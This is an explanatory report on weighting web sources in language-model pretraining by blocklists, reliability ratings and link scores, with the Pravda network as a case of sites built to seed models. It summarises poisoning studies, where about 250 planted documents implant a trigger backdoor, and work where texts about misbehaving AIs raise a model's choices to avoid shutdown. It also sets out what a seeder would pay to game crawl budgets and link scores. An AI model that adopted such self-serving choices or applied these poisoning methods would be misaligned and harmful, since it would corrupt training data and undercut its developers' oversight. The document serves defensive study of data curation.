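# Domain reputation and link scores as weights for web sources in language model pretraining

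## What it means to weight web text by its source

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In this stage, a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. This text is the model's pretraining corpus, and most of it comes from the web. Developers discard most of what a web crawler collects and use some of the rest several times. To decide which pages to discard, keep or repeat, they can look at a page's text or at its origin, including which site published it, who links to that site, how many people visit it, and whether Wikipedia cites it. Information about a page's origin is a source signal. A rule or classifier that evaluates a page by its text alone is a content filter.

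Source signals look attractive when some people write web pages for models to learn from. Anyone can write a page that reads well, and a language model can produce a million of them, but a reputation ought to be harder to build. Whether source signals can protect a corpus depends on how much harder, and for which kinds of reputation.

### From a web page to a training token

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives figures for most of the route. The route begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links and downloads pages. Olmo 3's corpus, like most open corpora, relies on Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a new archive about once a month. Each archive holds roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The Olmo team used 104 archives,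 up to the end of 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents, many of them repeat fetches of the same page.

Next, text extraction software strips out the page's code and keeps the readable text. A URL filter then checks each address against a blocklist of spam and adult sites, and text rules remove pages that are too short or too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols, or not in English. Together, these filters left 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the starting number. The blocklist probably accounts for little of the reduction. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes another corpus built from Common Crawl, in which a blocklist applied after exact duplicates were removed cut 41.4 billion documents to 39.1 billion, a loss of 5.5%.

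Deduplication reduced the Olmo pool to 9.7 billion documents. Where several pages were nearly identical, the team kept the one Common Crawl had fetched most recently. So when a newspaper and a site that copies it carry the same article, the crawl date determines which copy stays in the corpus, regardless of either site's reputation.

A small classifier then scored every remaining document for quality, and another sorted the documents into 24 topics. Within each topic, the team split the documents into twenty bands by score and sampled the bands at different rates. In the report's example, this sampling drops the bottom 40% and includes the top 5% seven times. About three quarters of the final mix, 4.51 trillion tokens, came from a pool of 8.14 trillion web tokens.

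After Common Crawl delivers its archive, the blocklist is the only step in this sequence that depends on where a page comes from. Other developers work in much the same way, and *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of existing Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous. A page that passes one pipeline will therefore probably pass several, which helps anyone trying to get text through them.

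"Site" can mean either a host or a registered domain. A host is the full server name in a web address, such as en.wikipedia.org. A registered domain is the part that someone registers and pays for, such as wikipedia.org, and it can contain any number of hosts. Common Crawl publishes link data at both levels, merging hosts into domains with the help of a public list of the suffixes under which people can buy names. If a developer scores each host separately, a domain owner can easily escape a bad score by adding a new host at almost no cost. Scoring whole domains means the owner would have to pay to register a new one, but it also gives the same score to all the unrelated people who publish on a shared blogging platform.

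### Five places where a source signal can act

1. Whether a crawler visits the site at all. For its collection of scientific PDFs, the Olmo team started its own crawler from academic sites and paper repositories, which favours a university's server over an unknown one.
2. How many of the site's pages the crawler fetches. Common Crawl gives each domain a crawl budget that depends partly on link scores. The number of pages it ends up with is still a poor guide to importance: Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, because its crawler obeys sites' restrictions and tries not to overload their servers.
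3. Whether the page stays in the corpus. A blocklist acts here, as a weight of zero.
4. How often training samples the page. Olmo 3 sets this from the text, but a developer could put a site score in the same place.
5. Whether the model sees the site's name.

Showing the model the name of each document's source doesn't add or remove any pages from the corpus. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the host name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the finished model would work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7 on ten benchmark tasks after 160 billion tokens, while an ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. Replacing each name with a random string again gave 56.7, so the gain did not come from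 the sites' reputations. The names help by showing which documents belong together, and any information about a group's reliability has to come from the text. Later results mostly fit this reading. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels did not, whereas *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that scores and labels also sped it up if they were fine-grained. None of these experiments included planted text, so they don't show whether a constant name helps a model to discount a propaganda site or to learn from it faster.

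Weights applied at the other points multiply. The number of tokens a site contributes to training is the number of pages fetched, times the share that survives filtering, times the average number of times each surviving page is sampled, times the average page length. Suppose two sites each hold 10,000 pages of 1,000 tokens, and one page in ten survives filtering on either site. The crawler fetches 2,000 pages from the site with the better link score and 200 from the other. After filtering, 200 pages remain from the first site and 20 from the second. If the developer also samples the first site three times and the second at a rate of one half, training uses 600,000 tokens from the first and 10,000 from the second. The tenfold difference in crawling and the sixfold difference in sampling produce a sixtyfold difference in tokens. If both weights come from the same link score, someone who fakes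 that score benefits from both.

### Seeders and the Pravda network

A seeder is a person or organisation that publishes web text to influence the models trained on it. Seeders often use manufactured sites, which exist mainly to carry planted text or to link to sites that do. The most closely studied set of such sites is the Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, whose pro-Russian sites pose as news outlets. According to *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), they mostly republish posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, along with Russian state media content. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* traces the operation to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, and maps its activity across more than 110 countries and regions.

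Estimates of the Pravda network's size vary with who is counting and what they count. The encyclopedia entry *Pravda network* cites Viginum, a French government agency, for at least 224 sites in April 2024. American Sunlight Project (2025), a report by an American non-profit, counted 182 domains and subdomains in February 2025, 108 of them newly investigated. ISD, which dates the launch to 2014, put the output at more than 5.8 million articles on 87 sites in November 2025. During 2024 the operators moved many of the sites onto versions of a single domain, news-pravda.com, so a count of registered domains now differs greatly from a count of hosts. The falling numbers therefore probably do not mean that the network is shrinking.

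Most of the articles are recent. The American Sunlight Project estimated at least 3 million articles a year, and Pulse-Z, citing ISD's research, reported about 6,000 a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. There seem to have been few readers at the start. Average traffic was 31,000 visits a month in November 2023, according to the encyclopedia entry.

Researchers suspect that the network's intended reader is a machine, partly because it publishes so much for so small an audience. The American Sunlight Project writes that the network "appears" to exist to flood language models, and DFRLab calls the aim almost certain, though both are inferring the motive. The evidence of intent is more direct for another Russian operation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the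 Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions. The documents include plans for reference sites in the style of Wikipedia, meant to influence search engines and chatbots, with some 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three such sites went up for Armenia before the hosting company blocked them.

The Pravda network also shows how the first stages of the pipeline work. DFRLab found that Common Crawl's archives held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The operators had made the site easier to crawl by providing a site map that lists the pages to fetch. Even so, the crawler had collected at most a sixth of the English articles, since DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* had already counted 257,800 articles on news-pravda.com when the whole network stood at 3.7 million. A page's presence in Common Crawl also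 doesn't prove that it is in any model's training data, because every later filter still applies.

A manufactured site can acquire real endorsements as well. Between July 2024 and July 2025, 919 sites outside the network linked to its articles. ISD examined 303 of them, all in English, and judged that 81% treated the article as a credible source. Every link score is computed from inbound links like these, some of which came from major news outlets.

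### Why a small amount of text might matter

Forty thousand pages could matter even in an archive of billions, because one experiment suggests that the success of a poisoning attack may depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their proportion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data of each. Each poisoned document was a snippet of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The goal was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over twenty times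 as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

The team put its documents directly into the training set. A seeder would have to get pages crawled and past the filters, and the Olmo 3 figures allow a rough estimate of how many pages that would take. About 15% of documents passed the first filters, and about a third of the deduplicated ones reached the final mix. An average page of original text would therefore have about a 5% chance of being included, and getting 250 pages into the mix would require about 5,000 crawled pages. Ordinary English prose should do better, because the first filters also discard every other language, but a page that ends in random tokens should do much worse. The Pravda network was publishing more than 5,000 articles a day in 2024, though much of its text is copied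 and deduplication would remove it.

None of this shows that 250 documents can change a model's answers about a war or a government. A made-up trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so the model learns no other response to it, but a model trained on a claim about a war also learns from everything else on the web about that war. Souly and colleagues tested only the gibberish attack and a few similarly narrow ones, such as a switch from English to German, and left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether an attack on pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

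*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring broad dispositions. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the training text about AI systems. Each model was addressed as an AI assistant and chose between an acceptable action and a self-serving one, such as avoiding shutdown, in thousands of short scenarios. The baseline model chose the self-serving action 45% of the time. When synthetic documents about badly behaved AIs made up about 1% of training, the figure rose to 51%. With the same amount of text about well-behaved AIs instead, the figure was 9%.

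For the question of planted text, the rise in misalignment from bad examples matters more than the fall from good ones, and the rise is fragile. On scenarios for which the team had written no matching documents, the model trained on bad examples had the same misalignment rate as the baseline, 40%, while good examples still cut the rate to 6%. After the same assistant training, the model trained on bad examples was less misaligned than the baseline. The models were small, and each condition had a single training run. The questions were about how an AI should act, so the results are weak evidence about beliefs on outside events.

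The dose was also far larger than anything a known seeder has published. One per cent of the Olmo 3 mix would be 59 billion tokens. At an assumed 500 tokens per article, everything the Pravda network had published by November 2025, in all its languages, comes to about 3 billion. Timing can make up for some of that difference. Tice and colleagues found that 500 million tokens added near the end of training had a larger effect on the raw models than ten times as many tokens spread throughout. Developers tend to reserve their best material for that late phase, and more than a fifth of Olmo 3's late mix is high-scoring web text, so a site that earns a high score could benefit a second time there.

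### Resistance

A source signal's resistance to seeders is what a seeder must pay to get one more token sampled, weighed against the legitimate text the developer loses by using the signal.

On the weaker of the two sites in the example above, each fetched page yields 50 sampled tokens on average. If we assume hypothetical prices of one cent to generate a page and $10 to register a domain, planted text costs 20 cents per thousand sampled tokens once the domain exists. After the crawler reaches its limit of 200 pages, the seeder needs another domain and pays $12 for the next 10,000 tokens, or $1.20 per thousand. The crawl budget therefore raises the price sixfold. Matching the 600,000 tokens of the stronger site would take sixty weak domains and cost $720.

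The seeder could instead build one site and fake its link score. The domain and 2,000 pages cost $30, so this is the cheaper option if faking the score costs less than $690. If it costs $100, the price of planted text drops to about 22 cents per thousand tokens, almost as low as it was before the budget had any effect. A signal that strongly rewards reputation therefore deters seeders only to the extent that reputation is expensive to fake.

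The definition has to count the loss of legitimate text, because otherwise a developer could defeat every seeder by training on nothing. Gao and colleagues report that in DCLM, a widely used filtered web corpus, the 2% of hosts with the most documents supply 65% of the text. A developer who kept only those hosts would lose the other 35%, including most small sites. Manufactured sites could still get in, because a host needs only a little over a hundred pages left after filtering to be in the top 2%.

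## Lists of blocked and approved sites

The simplest source signal is a list of site names. A blocklist gives a weight of zero to every site on it, while an approved list gives zero to every site not on it. Most open corpora use a blocklist, and several use the same one, from the University of Toulouse. That list was originally meant to help universities block sites on their networks.

### How the address filter works

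RefinedWeb, a corpus of about 5 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl, set the pattern. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, describe a filter that looks only at a page's address and runs before any costlier processing. It has three parts:

1. The Toulouse list. The team used ten of its categories, which hold about 4.6 million domains. Adult sites make up 98.9% of the entries. The rest include 42,445 phishing and malware sites, 1,365 online casinos and 390 sites in a category for hate and racism.
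2. Words in the address. The team wrote three word lists. A word from the strictest list rules out an address even if punctuation splits the word up, since some sites do this to escape filters. A word from the second list has to appear whole. Words from the third could also occur in the address of a medical or legal page, so it takes two of them to rule the page out.
3. Reference sites. The team also blocked sixteen domains that it regarded as good sources, including wikipedia.org, arxiv.org, stackexchange.com and reddit.com. Other developers often add text from these sites separately, and the team wanted to avoid duplicates. It also wanted to show that ordinary web pages were enough to train a good model.

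Before relying on the Toulouse list, the team ran it over 832 million pages, of which 6.04 million (0.73%) matched. It then checked every entry with more than 4,000 matches and found blogging platforms and pop culture news sites among them. Fewer than 100 domains were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for a significant part of the text it would have removed. This check could only catch mistakes about large sites, so small sites listed by mistake stay blocked.

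Later corpora kept the blocklist but mostly stopped excluding sites such as Wikipedia. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used the adult blocklist for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens but left Wikipedia pages in. *FineWeb2* (2025) extends the corpus to other languages and starts from the same filtered pages, so blocking a site removes it from every language.

The newest pipelines still work this way, but their filters remove very different shares of text. *Olmo 3* took its banned words from the RefinedWeb and FineWeb lists and removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the total, while its filters on document length removed 40%. *FLUX* looked up each page's registered domain in the Toulouse list and removed 12,057 of roughly 235 million documents, or about 0.005%. CuraWeb's blocklist removed 5.5%. Differences in how pages are matched to lists may explain part of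 the gap. Because FLUX checks only the registered domain, it would never match a list entry that names a single host.

None of these teams measured the effect of the blocklist alone on the trained model. The FineWeb team tested it together with language and text filters, and the combination helped. In the FLUX experiments, a small model averaged 41.8 on nine benchmarks when its training text had passed through only address and language filters, and 45.5 when it had also passed through text filters. The blocklist removes so few pages that a large effect from it would be surprising.

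### Malware lists and reliability lists

None of the ten Toulouse categories in RefinedWeb covers propaganda or false news, so there is no reason for this kind of list to include a fake news site that carries no pornography or malware.

Lists of dangerous sites and lists of unreliable ones hardly overlap. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) lists 2,672 domains, nearly all with known credibility problems. Google Safe Browsing, which flags malware and deceptive pages, flagged only two of them. The domains had a median age of 14 years, whereas phishing domains tend to be new. A developer who wants to keep out unreliable sites therefore needs a separate list, and lists of unreliable sites are much shorter. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gathered public labels for websites, with 649,825 domains in the phishing datasets and 4,818 in the misinformation datasets.

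### Approved lists and reference sites

RealNews is probably the best-known corpus built from an approved list. Rowan Zellers and colleagues created it in 2019 to study machine-written fake news, and took from Common Crawl only the 5,000 or so news domains that Google News indexed. A team at Google later restricted its own web corpus, C4, to the same domains. This removed about 95% of the text that had passed C4's other filters, reducing the corpus from 745 gigabytes to 35. The smaller corpus helped mainly on questions about news articles.

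Developers more often use approved sites to supplement the web crawl. They download Wikipedia or arXiv directly, clean the text with tools made for that site, and choose how many times to repeat it. Penedo and colleagues surveyed earlier models and found that developers most commonly sampled such sources one to five times.

The Olmo team reports training Olmo 3 on the available arXiv text about 2.4 times and on a collection of mathematical web pages about 4.5 times in the main stage. The team used only two thirds as many Wikipedia tokens as were available, so Wikipedia got no extra weight at this stage. Wikipedia got more weight in the later stage for high-quality data, where questions and answers generated from it supplied 3% of the tokens, compared with 0.04% for Wikipedia text in the main stage. For OLMo 2, the previous generation, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports one pass over the whole mix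 for the smaller models and 1.5 for the largest, with no separate repetition of Wikipedia or arXiv in the main stage.

For many other models, outsiders have to guess. When Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb in 2024, they noted that the training sets of Llama 3 and Mixtral, two popular families of downloadable models, were not public and that very little was known about how their developers made them. This secrecy keeps seeders from learning exactly which sites receive the most weight, but it also keeps anyone else from checking whether a tampered source received extra weight.

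Downloading a site separately helps against seeders because the copy can be old. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023 and its arXiv papers from April 2023 or earlier, although its web pages run to the end of 2024. Nothing a seeder added to Wikipedia after March 2023 could enter the training data through that copy, but the copy also lacks honest corrections made after that date.

Models may not need the extra reference text. RefinedWeb models, trained without the sixteen blocked domains, outperformed models trained on The Pile, an older corpus that mixes web pages with many of those sources. DataComp-LM found that the benefit of adding reference text depends on how well the developer filtered the web text.

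### Expert ratings of reliability

Several organisations rate whole news sites. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, the company NewsGuard scores sites out of 100 using nine criteria, such as whether they publish false content and whether they correct their errors, and classes those scoring below 60 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check grades sites' factual reporting on a ten-point scale.

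Wikipedia's volunteer editors have kept their own list of frequently discussed sources since 2018. They rate sources through public discussion, in categories from generally reliable to blacklisted. The list guides editors on what to cite but doesn't automatically approve sources or ban them outright. A source usually gets an entry after editors have argued about it more than once, so a new site that nobody has tried to cite will be missing.

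The largest combined set is Domain Quality Ratings. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, collected ratings of 11,520 domains from six expert sources. The smallest source, a set of ratings by professional fact-checkers, covered 60 domains, and the largest, NewsGuard, covered 8,178. One source lists only unreliable sites. The other five gave 16,504 ratings, 29% of the 57,600 there would be if each had rated every domain. The team estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones, then used principal component analysis to combine each domain's ratings into one score from 0 to 1. The analysis chose the weights that captured the most variance in the ratings, and the resulting score accounted for 68% of it. The published version omits NewsGuard's ratings because the company doesn't allow others to publish aggregates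 that include them.

Before any estimation, the correlations between pairs of sources ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Lin and colleagues read this as substantial agreement, and the raters do substantially agree on which sites are better than others. They agree less on which sites fall above a given cutoff, which a developer needs to filter by rating. At a cutoff of 0.60, a developer would drop Fox News using NewsGuard's score of 0.57 but keep it using the 0.61 from Ad Fontes Media, another rating company. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

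CRED-1 is smaller and lists almost only problem sites. Half of its domains are categorized as "mixed", meaning they publish some factual reporting alongside biased or misleading content, so blocking the whole list would remove a good deal of accurate text. A site's category determines at least half of its score. Smaller parts come from an existing credibility rating, the number of its claims that fact-checkers have reviewed, its traffic rank and its age. Older domains score higher, which is odd because Loth and colleagues themselves conclude that age is a poor guide to misinformation.

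Both sets of ratings were designed for misinformation research and for tools that warn readers. Neither team trained a language model on text selected with its ratings, so it is unknown whether they would improve one. The ratings also concentrate on news, so they would mostly not cover the Wikipedia-style reference sites in the Russian plans.

### What happens to a site on no list

The monthly web graphs that Kondrup and colleagues built from Common Crawl contain between 45 and 51 million domains. If we take 50 million as a round number:

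11,520 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.023%

That is one domain in about 4,300. The share of all domains is even lower, because the graphs leave out domains with very few links. The share of text is probably much higher, since established news sites have large archives. Raters can't close a gap this large by working harder. Between October and November 2024, more than 9 million domains, or 19% of those in the graph, were new to it, though many were probably old sites that the crawler had missed the month before. Kondrup and colleagues instead train models to predict ratings for unrated sites.

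The effect of a list therefore depends mostly on how the developer treats unlisted sites. Suppose a seeder registers a new domain for $10 and fills it with planted articles. If the developer keeps every site that isn't on the blocklist, the new site gets the same weight as any other unknown site. Once raters add it to the list, the seeder can pay another $10 and publish the same articles on a new domain. If the address filter runs before deduplication, as it does in Olmo 3, deduplication won't catch the new copies because the filter has already removed the old ones.

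If the developer instead keeps only sites on an approved list, the new site contributes nothing. The seeder then has to get text onto an approved site, which may be far harder. But the developer also loses all the honest sites that nobody has rated, including most small ones and most new ones.

A compromise would be to sample unlisted sites at half the normal rate. A seeder would then need twice as many pages to contribute the same number of training tokens, but can easily generate them. A local newspaper that started last month can't double its reporting, so it loses half its influence. The discount therefore hurts honest newcomers more than it hurts seeders, unless something else distinguishes the two.

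Blocklists work better against an operation that keeps the same domain name. The Pravda network moved many of its sites to subdomains of news-pravda.com, so a single entry would cover all of those sites if the developer matched registered domains rather than individual hosts.

### Delay and disputes

Someone has to notice a site before rating it, so lists can miss new sites. CRED-1 describes the state of its sources in February 2026, and one of its two source lists goes back to 2016. Among the 2,325 domains with a known registration date, the youngest was 0.9 years old. Late entries can still help developers, who can apply a current list to old Common Crawl archives and remove pages collected before anyone suspected the site, but this doesn't help models already trained on those pages.

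Ratings also draw political attacks. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of being part of a "censorship cartel" in a letter to large technology companies. NewsGuard responds to such criticism by saying that it applies the same apolitical criteria to every site and asks publishers for comment before marking them down. The combined scores from Lin and colleagues, which exclude NewsGuard, don't show a simple partisan split. The left-wing Daily Kos gets 0.41 and the right-wing Daily Caller 0.47, while Fox News gets 0.53 and the liberal channel MSNBC 0.59. This is only weak evidence of fairness because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, averaging wouldn't remove a bias that all the raters share.

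They also point out that no domain publishes content of uniform quality. Low-rated sites often reprint Associated Press (AP) stories, so a developer who blocks such a site loses those stories along with the false ones, though other sites usually carry the AP stories too.

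## How link-based scores are calculated

Expert ratings cover about one domain in 4,300, while a link score covers every domain in a web graph because a computer can calculate it from links without anyone reading the site. Common Crawl publishes two such scores, PageRank and harmonic centrality. Both treat an inbound link as a sign of importance, but they add links up in different ways and often rank the same domain differently.

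### From pages to a web graph

Common Crawl built its first web graph from the links in three months of crawled pages (Common Crawl, 2017). A program extracted the links and reduced each one to a pair of host names, the host it came from and the host it pointed to. It then gave every host a number and stored the graph as pairs of numbers.

Merging pages in this way makes the graph much smaller, because it removes links within a site and combines all links from one site to another into a single link. In *The Graph Structure in the Web*, Meusel, Vigna and colleagues (2015) built a graph of 3.6 billion pages and 129 billion links from one 2012 crawl. Merging pages into hosts reduced it to 101 million hosts and 2 billion links, and merging hosts into domains reduced it to 43 million domains and 623 million links.

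Suppose a newspaper's pages link 999 times to a health agency and once, in a reader's comment, to a seeder's site. PageRank can count every link separately, as in the definition used in *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020). The agency then receives 99.9% of the score the newspaper passes to the two sites. If repeated links are instead merged into one, each site receives half. Merging therefore stops a seeder from gaining by repeating a link, but it also gives one careless link the same weight as 999 deliberate ones.

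Merging also hides why a link exists. Common Crawl's web graphs include links that load images, fonts and scripts, according to its *cc webgraph statistics*. In the domain graph that Meusel and colleagues built, gmpg.org, which hosts a technical vocabulary, ranked second by PageRank and ninth by harmonic centrality.

Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) reports 240.4 million hosts connected by 3.7 billion edges, and 118.0 million domains connected by 2.8 billion. Someone who owns one domain can create a thousand hosts that all link to the same target, which adds a thousand edges to the host graph but only one to the domain graph. But on a shared blogging platform, one domain score can cover millions of sites. Wordpress.com ranked 18th in the 2021 domain graph and had 5.9 million known subdomains, according to *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a talk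 by one of the organisation's engineers.

Many nodes in these graphs are sites that the crawler never visited. In the 2017 graph, the crawler had fetched pages from only 17% of the hosts. The rest were included only because other pages linked to them, so any links on their own pages are missing.

### Five scores

In the formulas below, x is the host being scored, n is the number of hosts, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of link steps from y to x.

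A host's in-degree is the number of hosts that link to it. Each linking host adds one to the count, no matter how many others it links to. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, call in-degree a good baseline but "easy to spam".

PageRank also depends on who is linking:

PR(x) = (1 − α)/n + α × Σ PR(y)/out(y), summed over every host y that links to x

Here out(y) is the number of hosts that y links to, and α is usually about 0.85. PR(x) is the share of time a surfer would spend at x if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random host. Equivalently, each host passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the hosts it links to.

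Harmonic centrality depends only on distances:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), summed over every other host y

A host that can reach x in one link adds 1 to x's score, a host that needs two links adds ½, and a host that cannot reach x adds nothing. Common Crawl's statistics page instead gives the formula with distances measured from x to other hosts, which would let a site raise its own score by linking to popular sites. The published ranking, with Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia near the top, fits Boldi and Vigna's inbound version much better.

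Katz centrality counts every path that leads to x, with longer paths counting for less:

K(x) = 1 + βP₁(x) + β²P₂(x) + β³P₃(x) + …

P₁(x) is the number of one-step paths ending at x, P₂(x) the number of two-step paths, and so on. β must be small enough for the sum to stay finite. Unlike PageRank, Katz centrality does not divide a host's score among its links, so a link from a directory that links to a million sites counts as much as a link from a host with the same score and only one outgoing link.

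Betweenness measures how often x lies on the way between two other hosts:

B(x) = Σ σ(y, z through x)/σ(y, z), summed over all pairs y, z that a path connects

σ(y, z) is the number of shortest paths from y to z, and the top of the fraction counts those that pass through x.

### A worked example

Take six hosts, A to F, and six links: A→B, B→A, B→C, D→A, E→A and F→C.

| Host | In-degree | PageRank | Harmonic centrality |
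|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 28.6% | 3.00 |
| B | 1 | 30.2% | 2.00 |
| C | 2 | 23.6% | 3.17 |
| D, E, F | 0 | 5.9% each | 0 |

Each score puts a different host first. For PageRank, it is easiest to replace the term (1 − α)/n with 1 and convert the results to shares at the end. Nobody links to D, E or F, so each has a score of 1. The other three follow from the links:

A = 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1 + B/2)

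B = 1 + 0.85 × A

C = 1 + 0.85 × (B/2 + 1)

Solving the first two equations together gives A = 4.89 and B = 5.16, which makes C = 4.04. Dividing each of the six scores by their total, 17.09, gives the percentages. C has no outgoing links, so the surfer always jumps from there to a random host. This helps all six hosts equally and leaves the shares unchanged.

For harmonic centrality, C gets 1 each from B and F, which are one step away, ½ from A, and ⅓ each from D and E. A gets a total of 3 from its direct neighbours and nothing else, because neither C nor F can reach it.

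B ranks first by PageRank, even though it has only one inbound link, because A links to nothing else. C ranks first by harmonic centrality because every other host can reach it, but its betweenness is zero because no path continues beyond it.

A single link from y to x also guarantees that x's harmonic score is at least half of y's, however many other sites y links to. A host that is d steps from y is at most d + 1 steps from x, and 1/(d + 1) is at least half of 1/d. Under PageRank, y's links to other sites would dilute the benefit to x. This supports the suggestion by Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, that one link from a well-connected site could raise harmonic centrality more than dozens from isolated ones.

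### Boldi and Vigna's axioms

Boldi and Vigna proposed three properties that a reasonable score should have and checked eleven scores against them. Their test cases combine a clique, in which every host links to every other, with a ring, in which each host links only to the next.

The size axiom concerns a clique and a ring with no links between them. If one group keeps growing while the other stays the same size, members of the growing group should eventually score higher. Under harmonic centrality, a host in a clique of k scores k − 1, and a host in a ring of p scores 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(p − 1). Both scores grow without limit, but the ring's grows very slowly. A ring needs 32 hosts to overtake a clique of five and about 4,550 to overtake a clique of ten.

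PageRank fails this axiom because every host in both groups gets the same score. A host in the ring receives everything its one neighbour passes on, while a host in the clique receives a small share from each of its neighbours, which adds up to the same amount. Closeness, the older score that harmonic centrality corrects, also fails. It is 1 divided by the sum of the distances to x from all hosts that can reach it, so a bigger group means a bigger sum and a lower score.

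To test the density axiom, Boldi and Vigna join a clique and a ring of equal size with a two-way link between one host in each. The axiom requires the linked host in the clique to score higher, because it has more neighbours. With five hosts in each group, harmonic centrality gives it 6.28, against 5.08 for the linked host in the ring. PageRank also satisfies the axiom. Closeness fails because it gives both hosts 1/19.

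Score monotonicity means that a new link to a host always raises that host's score. Harmonic centrality has this property because a new link shortens at least one distance to the host and lengthens none. PageRank has it if the linking host's score is above zero. Closeness does not have it. For example, a host with one inbound link scores 1, and a link from a second, otherwise unconnected host lowers that score to ½.

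Of the eleven scores, only harmonic centrality satisfies all three axioms. In-degree and Katz centrality satisfy density and monotonicity but only half of the size axiom, because the hosts in a ring score the same however long the ring is. Betweenness fails density and monotonicity.

None of the axioms accounts for an adversary. Score monotonicity guarantees that a link raises its target's score even if a seeder created the link. The size axiom requires that members of a growing group eventually outscore members of a fixed one, and a group of manufactured sites can grow as fast as its owner registers domains. PageRank's failure to satisfy the size axiom therefore looks rather like a strength, although the members of a closed group can still direct their scores towards one target.

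Common Crawl's statistics page describes harmonic centrality as harder to game than PageRank. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the axioms. Was and Skibski show that PageRank resists one kind of manipulation, since copying all of a page's links any number of times changes no page's score. They add that it is not resilient to other kinds.

Boldi and Vigna also tested the scores on a search task, with 149 queries over about 25 million government web pages. They ranked the matching pages by link score alone and counted how many of the top ten were relevant. Harmonic centrality did best of the link scores at 14.2%, compared with about 11% for PageRank and 5.8% for no ranking. A standard text-based ranking reached 56.4%. When they removed links between pages on the same host, the best PageRank setting scored 13.0% and harmonic centrality 12.6%. Host and domain graphs also leave out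 those links, so the second comparison is more relevant to Common Crawl's scores, and it shows no advantage for harmonic centrality. The differences between link scores are small enough to be due to chance.

### Calculating the scores for 100 million domains

Calculating a domain's exact harmonic score requires the distance to it from every other domain. *CC rank checker*, an independent site that indexes Common Crawl's rankings, lists 135 million domains in the October 2026 graph, so scoring them all exactly would require about 18 quadrillion distances. *In-Core Computation of Geometric Centralities with HyperBall* (Boldi and Vigna, 2013) reports that exact scores for a graph of just 4.2 million Wikipedia pages took a few days to calculate on 40 processor cores.

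Their HyperBall algorithm, which Common Crawl uses, approximates the scores in rounds:

1. Give each domain a set that contains only itself.
2. In each round, add to a domain's set the sets of all the domains that link to it. After t rounds, the set contains every domain that can reach it in t steps or fewer.
3. Count how many members the set gained in round t. These domains are exactly t steps away, so divide their number by t and add the result to the score.
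4. Stop when no set changes.

Storing the sets in full would take too much memory, so HyperBall keeps a small counter for each one. The counter turns each member into a random-looking string of bits and records the longest run of zeros at the start of any string. About one string in a thousand starts with ten zeros, so a longest run of ten suggests a set of about a thousand members. To reduce the effect of chance, each counter divides the members among several registers, each of which records its own longest run. To merge two sets, HyperBall keeps the larger value for each register, so a domain that belongs to both sets is not counted twice.

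With 16 registers, the typical error in a set's estimated size is up to about 26%, and with 256 it is under 7%. On a graph of 4.8 billion pages, a 40-core machine needed 96 minutes and 73 GiB of memory with 16 registers, and seven hours and 875 GiB with 256. If memory use scales with the number of points in the graph, 135 million domains would need roughly 2 GiB with 16 registers or 25 GiB with 256.

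PageRank is simpler to approximate. The program starts by giving every domain the same score, applies the formula to all of them, and repeats with the new scores. Each round leaves at most 85% of the previous error, so less than 0.03% of the original error remains after 50 rounds. Common Crawl uses a faster variant, the Gauss–Seidel method, which uses each new score as soon as it is calculated.

A laptop with 32 GiB of memory can process a domain graph of about 100 million nodes, according to Nagel's message in *Page Rank in 2025*, a mailing list thread started by Bertasi (2025). The graphs are free to download, so a seeder could add planned links to a copy and recalculate the scores before paying for the links.

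### How the two scores disagree about real sites

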